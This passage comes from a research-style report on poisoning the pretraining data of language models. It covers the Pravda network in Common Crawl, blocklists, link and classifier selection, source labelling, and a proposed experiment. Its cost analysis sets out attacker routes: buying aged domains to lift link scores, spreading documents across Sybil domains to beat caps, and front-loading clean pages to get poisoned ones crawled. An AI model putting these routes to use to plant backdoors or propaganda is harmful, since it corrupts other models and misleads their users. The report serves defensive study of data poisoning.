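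There is also no direct evidence that a model has learned from the network's pages. DFRLab tested for memorised text by giving Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it continued with the original words. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the test could not cover them.

The model did reproduce, almost word for word, an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about alleged US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had captured the article at least 17 times in 2023. The model did not reproduce text from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian influence campaign, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Filters may have removed those pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them, since models memorise repeated text most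 easily. The clearest case of Russian propaganda in a model's training data therefore comes from a well-known broadcaster rather than a mass-produced site.

DFRLab cites the 250-document result as a reason for concern. But that result involved a gibberish backdoor, and pro-Russian articles are more like the planted comments about brands, which had little effect on the larger models after instruction tuning.

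### Domain age and the delay before a blocklist

Domain age would have been a poor defence. The oldest sites were ten years old when the Western ones appeared, and their early content gave raters little reason to rate them poorly. The five Western domains were new, but a 32-day wait would have excluded only their first month of content.

The network then moved most of its sites to subdomains of news-pravda.com. The American Sunlight Project noticed that every new subdomain has the same registration date as the parent domain, so a lookup makes a new site seem as old as the rest. The move also made blocking easier, because a single blocklist entry for news-pravda.com would cover 137 of the 182 addresses the project counted.

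| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2013 | The oldest sites on the French list appear |
| June 2023 | The five Western sites begin to publish |
| February 2024 | The French agency exposes the network |
| June 2024 | Researchers report the move to subdomains |
| November 2024 | Common Crawl holds 37 English-language Pravda articles |
| November 2025 | Common Crawl holds about 40,000 |

A blocklist based on the first French report would have come almost eight months after the Western sites began publishing, and it would have missed news-pravda.com until someone added that domain. Users of a chatbot that searches the live web could have seen the pages throughout that delay. A corpus builder has more time because a new blocklist can also filter an older crawl, so the delay matters for training only if the builder finishes the corpus before the list is complete. Nearly all of the 40,000 English-language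 captures happened after researchers had identified the new domain.

At least one developer has used blocklists to remove the network and other sanctioned Russian sites while preparing data for a model that covers 34 European languages (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026, *TildeOpen LLM*). The data sources included FineWeb 2, a multilingual version of FineWeb. Bergmanis and colleagues don't say how many Pravda pages they found.

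Blocking worked here because the network was conspicuous. It published thousands of articles a day, and the five Western sites shared a server address, page template and external links, so investigators who found one site could find the others. Someone who needs only 250 documents could put them on a few unrelated sites and might never attract an investigation.

### Links from Wikipedia and established media

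Links can make the network look more trustworthy than it is. In December 2023, an editor added two pravda-fr.com articles as sources to a French Wikipedia page about a naval operation in the Red Sea, the day after the page was created. By March 2025, Wikipedia had 1,907 links to 162 of the network's sites, on 1,672 pages in 44 languages, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025). The Russian edition had 922 of the links, the Ukrainian edition 580 and the English edition 133. The most cited site was crimea-news.com, one of the network's older sites. Some editors may have added these links to promote the network, but others probably just needed a source for a local event.

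*Link by link* (2025), a report by ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, found 919 outside sites that had linked to the network between July 2024 and July 2025. ISD's analysts read one page from each of the 303 English-language sites. On 81% of those pages, including ones from The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes, the writer treated the Pravda article as a credible source. Only 3% explained that the article came from a Russia-aligned operation.

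Link-based scores don't distinguish between these uses. NewsGuard linked to a Pravda article to expose it, and PageRank would count that link the same as one from a writer who believed the article. Under TrustRank, a link from any checked news site would pass some trust to the network. Links may also bring more crawling. DFRLab thinks Common Crawl began to collect more of news-pravda.com in November 2024 because its crawler had started to rank the domain higher. That would fit the growing number of links, though nobody has shown that the links were the cause.

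A corpus builder who blocks the network's domains can ignore its link scores, but Wikipedia sentences based on its articles stay in the corpus. The texts that the network copies from news agencies and Telegram channels also stay, and other sites can copy from the same sources.

### Propaganda outside the blocklist

Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, measured how much propaganda a blocklist would miss. They collected search results for queries about 20 pro-Kremlin narratives. Trained annotators read 2,183 of the pages, in nine languages, and judged that 388 supported the narrative in question. A blocklist of known Russian propaganda sites caught 35% of these, and 57% of the pages it flagged did not support the narrative.

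Of the 251 supporting pages that the blocklist missed, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news organisations, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. One was a commentary in the German newspaper taz, which argued that sanctions on Russia were hurting Europe instead. Many people hold that view independently of the Kremlin, so a builder might reasonably want to keep such an article. The study therefore shows that removing propaganda networks leaves most of the pages that make the same arguments, not that blocklists fail to remove the networks.

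Judging each page by its text works better, but filtering a corpus this way would still produce many mistakes. The strongest language model in the study caught 69% of the supporting pages, and 73% of its flags were correct. Smaller models often flagged a page just because it discussed the subject. Bergmanis and colleagues still found Russian propaganda after applying their blocklists, so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics and dropped the topics related to geopolitics, history, war and LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents, probably including some by Russians who oppose the war.

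## Experiments that select, weight or label training text by source

Besides keeping or blocking a site, a corpus builder can sample some sites more heavily than others, or show the model the name of the site each text came from. Researchers have tried both, but almost always to make models more capable, so their results are only indirect evidence about poisoning.

### From Reddit votes to text classifiers

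For GPT-2, released in 2019, OpenAI collected only pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three karma (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes), which gave about 8 million documents. The votes were a sign that somebody had found the page worth reading, though a few accounts could cast enough votes to meet the threshold. The rule also limited the corpus to pages that people share on Reddit, which contain far too little text for today's models.

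Later builders used votes to train text classifiers instead. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained the classifier behind DCLM-baseline on 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages, used as examples of ordinary text. The other half, the good examples, came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions and answers, and from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The team paired each forum question with its highest-scoring answer and kept only pairs whose answer scored at least 5. The classifier scores each page by its resemblance to the good examples, and the team kept the top 10%.

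Li and colleagues' classifier worked better than imitating GPT-2's corpus. They scored models on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 means random guessing and 100 means perfect accuracy. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 41.0 with their classifier, 34.7 when the good examples came from OpenWebText2, an open corpus built on Reddit links, and 35.7 when they came from Wikipedia.

Reddit votes therefore still influence what enters the corpus, but a page now needs the right style rather than votes of its own. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the good examples are mostly instructions and question-and-answer text rather than encyclopedic prose. The classifier doesn't use the page's address.

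Builders have also given extra weight to reputable sources. Li and colleagues tested a common recipe in which a third of the training text comes from Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and GitHub. Compared with using crawled text alone, the recipe raised the score by 2.2 points for C4, a loosely filtered crawl, but lowered it by 1.2 points for DCLM-baseline, whose pages a good classifier had chosen.

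### Selecting pages by a site's links

Li and colleagues also tested whether a site's standing on the web helps select good text. They took each host's PageRank from Common Crawl's link graph, left out hosts missing from the graph, and sorted the pages into five groups by this score. They then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each group, and another on a sample from all five.

The mixed sample scored 27.8, and the separate groups scored between 26.1 and 27.3. The pages with the highest PageRank scored lowest. Since every group scored below the mixed sample, narrowing the range of sites may do harm whichever sites remain. The team did not examine variation between repeated runs in much detail, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

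Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, looked for a better use of the same link graph. Their method, WebGraphMix, mostly uses betweenness centrality, which measures how often a host lies on the shortest path of links between two other hosts. Every page gets its host's score. They then trained models of the same size on different selections from one pool of filtered web text:

| How they chose the training text | Average accuracy on 23 tasks |
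|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 39.8% |
| Hosts with the highest score on a substitute for PageRank | 39.6% |
| Half from the most central hosts, half from the least central | 41.4% |
| Pages with the highest scores from DCLM's classifier | 42.3% |
| Half central and half peripheral, combined with the classifier's scores | 43.8% |

The last figure is somewhat inflated because the team tried several link scores and mixing ratios and reported the best. But all 18 combinations of link scores and classifier scores beat the classifier alone, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Model size also seems to matter, since with about 400 million parameters, the best mixture of central and peripheral hosts beat uniform sampling by only 0.1 points.

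The most central hosts were facebook.com, google.com, youtube.com and linkedin.com, followed by English Wikipedia. These hosts are not especially trustworthy, since users write much of the text on most of them. The least central hosts included a dance-film company and a personal site with creative writing. Choosing only central hosts improved symbolic reasoning but lowered the average in the other four task categories. Choosing only peripheral hosts raised scores for science and factual knowledge by 1.2 points, probably because small sites cover subjects that big ones leave out.

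This recipe could make poisoning easier. An attacker's new site has few links, so it would probably be among the least central hosts, which supply half of the training text. If that half came from the least central quarter of the pool, a page there would be twice as likely to end up in the training text as under uniform sampling.

Adding the classifier could make this worse. Among peripheral hosts, the best recipe favours the pages with the highest classifier scores, and anyone can download DCLM's classifier and test a page against it. Poison Fountain's faulty text already passes that classifier more often than real English pages do. Badoni and colleagues were not trying to resist attackers, and nobody appears to have tested the recipe on a poisoned pool.

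### Judging a host by a few pages

A builder could ignore links and judge each host by the text on it, but this works only if pages on the same host tend to get similar scores. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, tested this for the Common Crawl Foundation with ten text classifiers on 3 million pages from about 530,000 hosts. Differences between hosts accounted for 43% to 62% of the variation in page scores, depending on the classifier. The rest was variation among pages on the same host, so even a perfect host score would leave 38% to 57% of the variation unexplained.

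A small sample can still reveal a lot about a host. If a share *r* of the variation lies between hosts, the average score of *m* random pages has a reliability of

*m* × *r* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*).

Reliability here means the share of the variation between such averages that comes from differences between hosts rather than from which pages were sampled. When *r* is 0.5, reliability is 0.5 for one page, 0.75 for three and 0.91 for ten, so the first few pages add the most information. In the crawl data, the share of high-scoring pages in a three-page sample had a correlation of 0.53 with the share among the host's remaining pages. The correlation rose to 0.57 with five pages and levelled off at around 15 to 20.

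Ostendorff proposes that a crawler fetch three pages from every host, score them, and then crawl the best hosts in full. In simulations with a small crawl budget, this collected up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same shallow depth. The ratio fell to 1.7 as the budget grew.

Link scores were a much weaker guide. When a crawler could fetch only 10% of the pages, visiting hosts in order of harmonic centrality collected 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as visiting them at random. Choosing hosts by their true share of high-scoring pages would have collected 4 to 8 times as many as random visits.

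Language explains part of this weakness. DCLM's classifier gives the typical non-English host a score of 0.29 and the typical English one 0.0005, although its training examples are in English. Centrality also differs between languages, so mixing them distorts the comparison. Restricting the comparison to English hosts changes the correlation between centrality and DCLM's score from slightly negative to 0.06, which is still very weak. Ostendorff suggests that language may also help explain why PageRank failed in the earlier test, though the pool in that test was mostly English.

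### Good pages first, poisoned pages later

None of these quality scores measures trust. Ostendorff defines quality as a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for training, which is only a substitute for a model's benchmark results. The classifiers take only a page's text as input, so they can't determine who owns a site, whether it has changed hands or whether its claims are true. The simulations used pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, and they included neither an attacker nor a trained model.

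An attacker could exploit a crawler that scores sites by their first few pages. The attacker could put copied textbook chapters on the home page and at the top of the sitemap, so that the site earns a high score and the crawler fetches the rest of it, including the poisoned pages. This would remove one of the attacker's main difficulties, getting enough pages crawled.

The crawler could choose its three pages at random from all the addresses it knows on the site, but three pages are too few to find rare poison. If 250 of a site's 1,000 pages are poisoned, all three will be clean 42% of the time (0.75³). If the attacker adds clean pages until the site has 5,000, the chance rises to 86%. The server may also detect the crawler and send it different text each time.

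Scoring pages throughout the crawl would be safer, since the crawler could stop when the scores fell. That should catch a site that switches to gibberish, but not one that switches to fluent falsehoods. Limiting how many pages the crawler takes from an unknown host would restrict both kinds of site, but would also lose good pages from large, obscure sites.

### Putting the site's name before the text

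Source labelling keeps every page and adds information about where it came from. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, MeCo puts the hostname, such as en.wikipedia.org, before every document. The model learns to predict the document but not the hostname. The last 10%, called the cooldown, uses plain documents so that the finished model also works without hostnames.

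A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten tasks after MeCo training on 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% after the same amount and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so MeCo matched it with 33% less data. The cooldown is essential, because a model trained with labels on every document until the end averaged 50.3% when tested without them.

The team could afford only one run per experiment, and a gain of one point is small. But labels helped at all four model sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and with three different corpora, which makes luck a less likely explanation. The team also tried other labels with the 1.6-billion-parameter model:

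| Label before each document | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7% |
| Host name, such as en.wikipedia.org | 56.7% |
| Full page address | 56.8% |
| Only the ending, such as org | 56.2% |
| A scrambled string for each host | 56.7% |
| A two- or three-word topic, written by a language model | 56.6% |

The scrambled strings are the most revealing test because a string such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0" carries no information about a site's reputation, but all documents from that site share it. Since these strings worked as well as real names, and topics worked almost as well, the benefit seems to come mainly from grouping related documents. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to concentrate on the most useful groups, or may just organise what it learns better, but they did not establish which. Even if the model does concentrate on the most useful groups, those would be the groups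 that most help it predict text, which are not necessarily the most honest.

Later studies also found that labelling training text helps, but with limits. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that putting the page's address before each document made perplexity fall faster during training. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed topic labels could also reduce the training data needed by about a fifth, but that combining an address with a quality score brought no further improvement. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels helped with long prompts but not short ones, because the models had become worse at identifying the kind of text from only a few words.

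### Would labels contain the poison?

A defender might hope that a model trained on source-labelled text would learn to produce gibberish only in text from the attacker's site, so the backdoor would have no effect if users never mentioned that site.

MeCo's results give a reason to doubt that source labels would contain a backdoor. The method is useful because what the model learns from labelled text carries over to ordinary use without labels, and a backdoor might carry over in the same way. If an attacker's 250 documents were spread evenly through training, about 25 would fall in the cooldown, where they have no label. That is well below the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, but the model would already have learned from the other 225.

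Labels also share the weaknesses of site-wide scores. A planted comment under a newspaper article would carry the newspaper's name, and so would anything a hijacker published on the newspaper's host.

The model doesn't need meaningful site names during training, but it can learn associations with them. Gao and colleagues put different site names before test questions that the model had to answer without worked examples. On a commonsense test, the trivia site factmonster.com raised accuracy from 54.7% to 60.9%, while the message board 4chan lowered it to 53.6%. Invented names such as factquizmaster.com also helped on some tasks, and English Wikipedia's name made the model less likely to produce toxic text.

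This suggests that a builder could get better answers from a model by training it with site names. It also suggests that a new domain could benefit from a respectable-sounding name, but the experiment doesn't show this because it changed the name when the model was being used. It did not test whether a model absorbs a false claim more readily when the claim appears under such a name in training.

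### Learning which sources are reliable

A model could in principle learn how reliable a source is from the training text, based on whether the source agrees with the rest of that text. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by fine-tuning a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

One experiment replaced the names of famous people with random aliases. The training data contained questions and answers about each alias, along with separate definitions that identified the person it stood for. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which represented sources. Definitions that began with the first string always agreed with the answers, while those that began with the second never did. For example, if a definition with the first string identified "xyz" as Cleopatra, the answer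 to what xyz did would be "queen".

In the next stage, the team trained the model on definitions of new aliases with no questions or answers. The string at the start of each definition was now the only clue to whether it was reliable. When the team asked about the new aliases, the model had learned more from definitions that began with the string previously used for reliable ones. The difference was small but held up over 20 repetitions. It became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. It was also larger when the string had been a more consistent guide to reliability.

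For a corpus builder, this is the most encouraging result on labels, because nobody told the model which source to believe. But the model also absorbed some of the false definitions in the first stage, even though they contradicted its other training data. And in one test, it absorbed more from definitions with a string it had never seen than from those with the reliable one. The researchers couldn't explain this, though the reliable string had the stronger effect when they trained on all the data at once. If real models behaved like this, an attacker might do better with a new domain than with one that had a long record of accuracy.

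An attacker could also exploit a good record by publishing thousands of correct statements under one name and then a few false ones. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, show how strongly a model can come to depend on a label that has always been right. They fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which the label "(Reward: 5)" always appeared beside the correct option. When they moved the label to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time.

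The nonsense word "Florp" worked as well as "Reward", so the effect did not depend on that particular word. Without any label, the models answered 72% to 78% of the questions correctly, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. Telling two of the models to ignore the label made almost no difference. But the label had to be reliable during training. In a version with science questions, a model followed a misleading label 95% of the time if the label had always been right in training, but only 5% of the time if it had been right half the time.

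Jia and Wu's labels marked individual answers, and the models could see them when choosing. A site name placed before a web page in pretraining is a much less direct hint, so its effect may be far weaker. Their result is most relevant to a system that shows the model a trust score alongside each page it reads. If an attacker could forge that score, the model might follow it even where it would otherwise have known the right answer.

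### How well models judge the sources they read

Ordinary pretraining gives a model few chances to learn about sources, because most of the text isn't labeled with its source. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested how well finished chatbots judge sources. They invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so that no model could already know the answers, and had GPT-4o write documents about them in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to a fan fiction site. Each document came with a web address, and the prompt told the chatbot being tested to ignore untrustworthy sources.

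In the first task, only an untrustworthy document contained the answer, and the model was supposed to say it didn't know. In the second, a good source and a bad one gave slightly different numbers. In the third, the model had to write a factual summary without using anything from the bad source. The table gives error rates with fan fiction as the bad source and, in the last two tasks, Britannica as the good one:

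| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore a bad source that has the only answer | 99.8% | 71.3% | 99.8% |
| Choose between two contradictory sources | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| Keep the bad source out of a summary | 29.5% | 6.7% | 48.7% |

All the models could identify the more trustworthy sources when prompted, but they often failed to use this information, particularly when nothing contradicted the bad source. An attacker can create the same situation with a claim about an obscure subject, as the Pravda network's articles did in the chatbot audits.

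*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a different method. The team asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named news site had given a different figure and asked again. They used 132 sites with expert scores from the aggregate by Lin and colleagues. A model that weighs sources well should change its answer more for reliable sites. When the same claim came from two sites, the more reliable one produced the larger change only 51% to 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A site's popularity had about twice the effect of its reliability, but both effects were tiny.

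Larger and newer models were better at resisting false figures but no better at weighing sources. The newest model tested was GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, so current models may do better. Asking a model to rate the site before answering helped somewhat. These ratings correlated with the experts' scores at 0.41, so the models had some information about the sites that they hardly used otherwise.

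Models do respond to source names in other ways. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), 11 of 13 models preferred institutional sources to individuals when the two gave conflicting facts. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that swapping the source names on news stories noticeably changed which stories a model selected, and that telling models to avoid bias did little to prevent this. Models can also follow a source too readily. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved towards a predictor's suggested answer even when the prompt said the predictor was right 0% of the time.

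Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that pretraining with source labels might teach models better judgement. This is plausible given the results on reliable strings, but Gao and colleagues didn't study how their labels interact with post-training, and nobody seems to have run the SMeL Test on a model pretrained with source labels. Better judgement while reading wouldn't necessarily protect a model during training, because a chatbot can reject a bad page and still have a backdoor from similar pages in its corpus.

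### The missing experiment

The selection and labelling studies mostly scored their models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and comprehension, which tend to miss backdoors. The rise from 39.8% to 43.8% in the WebGraphMix experiments is therefore no evidence of whether that recipe lets in more or less poisoned text.

Souly and colleagues scattered poisoned documents at random through the training corpus, without giving them a realistic source. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* varies the share of poisoned tokens but not their source. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains models on the same poisoned corpus with and without source weights or source labels.

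Earlier experiments can be used to predict roughly how weighting would affect an attack. If a builder halves the chance of sampling an attacker's site, training would include about 125 of the site's 250 documents, and the experiments suggest how well an attack of that size would work. The open question is whether the builder would down-weight the right sites. Labeling leaves all 250 documents in the corpus, so the document count can't be used to predict how well the attack would work.

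An experiment could test both by comparing five ways of training the same model:

| Training method | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Uniform sampling without labels | Shows how many poisoned documents the attack needs normally |
| More weight for sites with high source scores | Tests weighting |
| The same weights, shuffled among the sites | Shows whether the scores matter or just the uneven sampling |
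| Site names before the text, then a cooldown | Tests labelling |
| Scrambled site names, then a cooldown | Shows whether the meaning of the names matters |

The poison would need realistic addresses, since both defences depend on them. It could appear on new domains in one version of the corpus, on old domains that had changed owners in another, and in a third in comments on well-rated sites, where *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* found that planted text often survives extraction. Each poisoned page would get the label and score that its site would have received. The researchers should fix the number of documents the attacker publishes and count how many each method lets through. If they put the same number into every training set, they would hide any benefit of weighting.

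Testing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, with three repetitions of each setup, would require 135 poisoned models and 15 clean ones for comparison. At 600 million parameters and 12 billion tokens each, the compute is manageable. Li and colleagues needed 26 hours on one H100 chip to train a model with 412 million parameters on 8.2 billion tokens. At that rate, all 150 models would take about 8,400 hours, a little over twice what the team used for a single model with 7 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens. Labels helped small models less in the MeCo experiments, so the most important comparisons would be worth repeating with larger models.

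The researchers would then test each model's response to the trigger with no site name in the prompt, with the attacker's site name and with a respected site's name. Labelling would have contained the backdoor if it worked only with the attacker's site name, but would have offered no protection in ordinary use if it worked equally well without a name. They should repeat these tests after post-training and measure accuracy on ordinary tasks, because a defence that removes the backdoor by discarding too much good text would be of little use.

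A second round of experiments should use false claims instead of gibberish. A backdoor can work without agreeing with the rest of the corpus, so training on it may do little to teach the model that its source is unreliable. False claims contradict other pages, at least on well-covered subjects, and the model in the alias experiments learned to distinguish between its sources from contradictions of that kind. Labels might therefore protect a model against propaganda even if they do nothing against a hidden trigger.

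## What source trust would cost an attacker and honest publishers

Nobody has tested source weights on a poisoned corpus, but simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much work or money they would add to an attack. Suppose an attacker wants 250 documents in the corpus, enough for the simplest backdoor. The attacker could put them on one new domain, spread them over many new domains, buy an old domain with a good record, or post them as comments on trusted sites.

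### A worked comparison

The corpus builder could sample low-trust sites at one tenth of the normal rate, accept at most ten documents from each low-trust domain, or drop every site whose score is below a minimum. Here "low-trust" means that a site has a poor score or none. The comparison rests on these assumptions:

- The crawler fetches every page on the attacker's own sites, and 91.9% of them pass the filters, the rate for the rebuilt tarpit.
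- Without a rule, the builder trains on every page that passes.
- A new domain costs $12 a year. An old one with incoming links costs $200, which is only a guess.
- The builder hasn't noticed that the old domain changed hands, so it still counts as trusted.
- The attacker comments only on pages that accept comments, no moderator removes any, and the crawler visits every page afterwards. The comments survive at the rates in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*.

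| Route | No rule | Sampling at one tenth | Cap of ten documents | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One new domain | 272 pages, $12 | 2,720 pages, $12 | Only 10 documents get in | Nothing gets in |
| 25 new domains | 272 pages, $300 | 2,720 pages, $300 | About 300 pages, $300 | Nothing gets in |
| One old domain | 272 pages, $200 | No change | No change | No change |
| Comments on trusted sites | 6,300 comments | No change | No change | No change |

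Sampling at one tenth forces the attacker to publish ten times as many pages, which is easy on a site the attacker owns. At the average length of the poisoned documents in the 250-document study, 2,720 pages come to about 4.6 million tokens, and a short script can produce that much gibberish. The rule works against an attacker who doesn't know about it, because only about 25 of the 250 documents would reach the model, and 100 were too few in that study.

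The crawler's limits make this rule more expensive for the attacker. If the crawler took only 53 pages from each of the attacker's sites, as Common Crawl did from the Nepenthes maze, the attacker would need 6 domains without the rule and 52 with it, raising the cost from $72 to $624.

A cap forces the attacker to buy more domains. The attacker needs 250 divided by the cap, rounded up, so a cap of 100 requires three domains ($36), a cap of ten requires 25 ($300), and a cap of one requires 250 ($3,000). The builder also has to decide what counts as one source. Blogging platforms give a free host name to anyone who opens an account, so an attacker could get around a cap per host there without buying any domains. A cap of ten per registered domain would prevent this, but it would also limit the whole platform to ten documents.

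### Getting past a minimum score

A minimum score keeps out new domains until they have some links. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* recommends harmonic centrality over PageRank for reducing link spam because it is harder to inflate with artificial links. At the scale of the real web, this is true of link farms. Common Crawl's graph for early 2026 has 124.6 million domains, and 31.5 million of them form a core whose domains can all reach one another by following links. If an established site is four links away from each domain in the core, the core contributes 31.5 million / 4, or about 7.9 million, to its harmonic centrality, while a farm of ten sites linking directly to a domain adds only 10 to that domain's score.

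A single link from the established site would give a new site a score of about 6.3 million, 80% of the established site's own. An attacker who has bought one old domain can therefore raise the scores of 25 new ones by linking to them from it. For $500, the attacker gets past both the cap and any minimum score that isn't close to the old domain's own.

Buyers can compare old domains before they pay. *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (Burns, 2026) describes a free tool that shows the link ranks of about 18 million domains and how those ranks have changed since 2023. It is meant for people who want their sites to appear in search results and chatbots' answers. *Page Rank in 2025* (Bertasi, 2025), a post to Common Crawl's mailing list, presents a side project for finding expired domains worth buying.

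If the builder combines the cap with one-tenth sampling, the attacker's cost depends on which comes first. Capping first leaves ten documents per domain, and sampling then keeps one of them on average, so the attacker needs 250 domains and $3,000. If sampling comes first, the attacker can still fill each domain's quota by publishing more pages, so 25 domains are enough. But capping first is harsher on honest sites, since a small site with ten good pages would contribute only one.

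None of these rules raises the cost of comments on trusted sites, because the comments share the site's good score. Giving trusted sites extra weight could help an attacker who posts comments there. If the builder trained on every trusted page twice, and the second pass had as much effect as a new document, 3,150 comments would be enough. A cap on pages from every domain, trusted or not, would exclude many of a large newspaper's pages, but the attacker could comment on trusted blogs that have fewer pages than the cap.

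### One attacker posing as many sources

Caps are cheap to get around because one person can own any number of domains. Computer scientists call this tactic a Sybil attack. John Douceur of Microsoft Research gave the standard analysis in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which covers networks where messages are a computer's only source of information about the others. Three of his results apply, by analogy, to websites.

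If a system admits anyone who can prove they have a certain level of resources, an attacker with ρ times that level can present at least ρ identities. For example, if a corpus accepts any publisher who pays $12 for a domain, someone with $3,000 can pose as 250 publishers.

Unless the system checks everyone simultaneously, an attacker can pass one check and reuse the same resources for the next. Similarly, a domain owner can let a name lapse once the crawler has stored its pages, because the text stays in the archive.

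Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem, because if admission requires *q* vouchers, an attacker who controls *q* accepted identities can admit an unlimited number of others. Link scores depend on this kind of vouching, which is why one bought domain can raise the scores of 25 new ones.

Douceur concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. He pointed out that some systems implicitly rely on such an authority, such as ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names. But the domain name system ensures only that each name has one registrant at a time, so one registrant can still hold many names.

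*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that trusted certification was the most common proposal. It also notes that someone has to check, usually by hand or in person, that nobody gets two certificates, and has to revoke lost and stolen ones. This is slow and expensive, but the expense is part of why it works. If verifying a publisher cost $500 in fees and time, and each publisher were capped at ten documents, the attacker would have to pay $12,500 for 25 identities, while an honest publisher would pay $500 once. A national newspaper could easily afford that, but a small publisher such as a village choir probably wouldn't pay it.

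### How much honest text the rules would remove

If half of the 443 million documents in two of FineWeb's monthly crawls came from low-trust sites, keeping only one in ten documents from those sites would remove about 200 million documents, nearly all of them from honest publishers. The same rule would remove about 225 of an attacker's 250 documents. The attacker could replace those by running a script for longer, but an honest publisher, such as a choir that posts about its concerts, can't write ten times as many pages.

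A minimum score could remove even more. A builder that accepted only domains in the core of Common Crawl's graph would reject about 93 million domains, or three quarters of the total. An attacker's domain could join the core with one link from a site in it and one link back.

New honest sites start without incoming links, however good they are. A site can also lose its score for reasons unrelated to the site itself. Burns reports that the monthly graphs cover between 94 and 163 million domains, so a small site may be in one month's graph and missing from the next.

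Common Crawl's crawler also uses link scores, so a little-known site could lose text twice, first when the crawler fetches fewer of its pages and then when the builder samples those pages less often. However, Common Crawl says that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented for their rank, because its crawler obeys robots.txt and tries not to overload servers.

Caps do the most harm to sites with many useful pages. *Organize the Web* (2025) counted about 18,500 domains with more than 1,000 documents and 14.7 million with fewer in a 200-billion-token sample of crawled text. A cap of 1,000 documents per domain would affect only about one domain in 800, but it would let an attacker put all 250 documents on one site. A cap low enough to prevent that would affect many more honest sites.

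Some of the lost pages would be hard to replace. *Data Scout* (2026) tested a crawler that searches for text on a chosen subject and fully explores the subdomains where it finds some. The mathematics text it collected was 70 times as relevant as a matched sample of the general web. Most of this text was on deep pages of sites that Common Crawl already included but had not crawled deeply enough. A cap of ten documents would discard nearly all of such a specialist site, unless the builder had already rated it as trusted.

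### Minority languages and dialects

The best evidence of who loses when builders select text comes from text filters rather than source scores. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Gururangan and colleagues that quality filters trained on Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas. The survey also reports that filtering removes minority dialects and less common languages, partly because programs often misidentify those languages.

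*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) compared how 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality scored crawled pages in African American Language and in mainstream white English. African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. Thirteen filters were more likely to remove the pages in African American Language. Such pages made up about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb but 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a version that keeps the most educational pages.

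Those shares are rough because a program identified the documents. When speakers of African American Language checked a sample from another corpus, they found features of the variety in fewer than half of the texts. The result is also hard to explain simply by Wikipedia being a biased standard, because two of the three filters that didn't disfavour African American Language used Wikipedia pages as good examples.

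Source rules would add to the effect of such filters. If a filter keeps dialect pages half as often as other pages, and the builder samples small sites at a tenth of the normal rate, dialect pages on small sites enter the corpus at a twentieth of it. But people also write in dialect on large social media platforms, which have very high link scores, so a source rule might spare some of that text. Nobody appears to have measured the combined effect.

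New sites in languages with few websites have a similar problem, because few other sites exist to link to them. *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026) reports that Common Crawl is working to improve its coverage of languages that large web datasets often overlook. Applying one minimum link score to all languages could easily discard that extra text. Setting a separate minimum for each language would help, though an attacker could then publish in whichever language had the lowest one.

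### When the text gives nothing away

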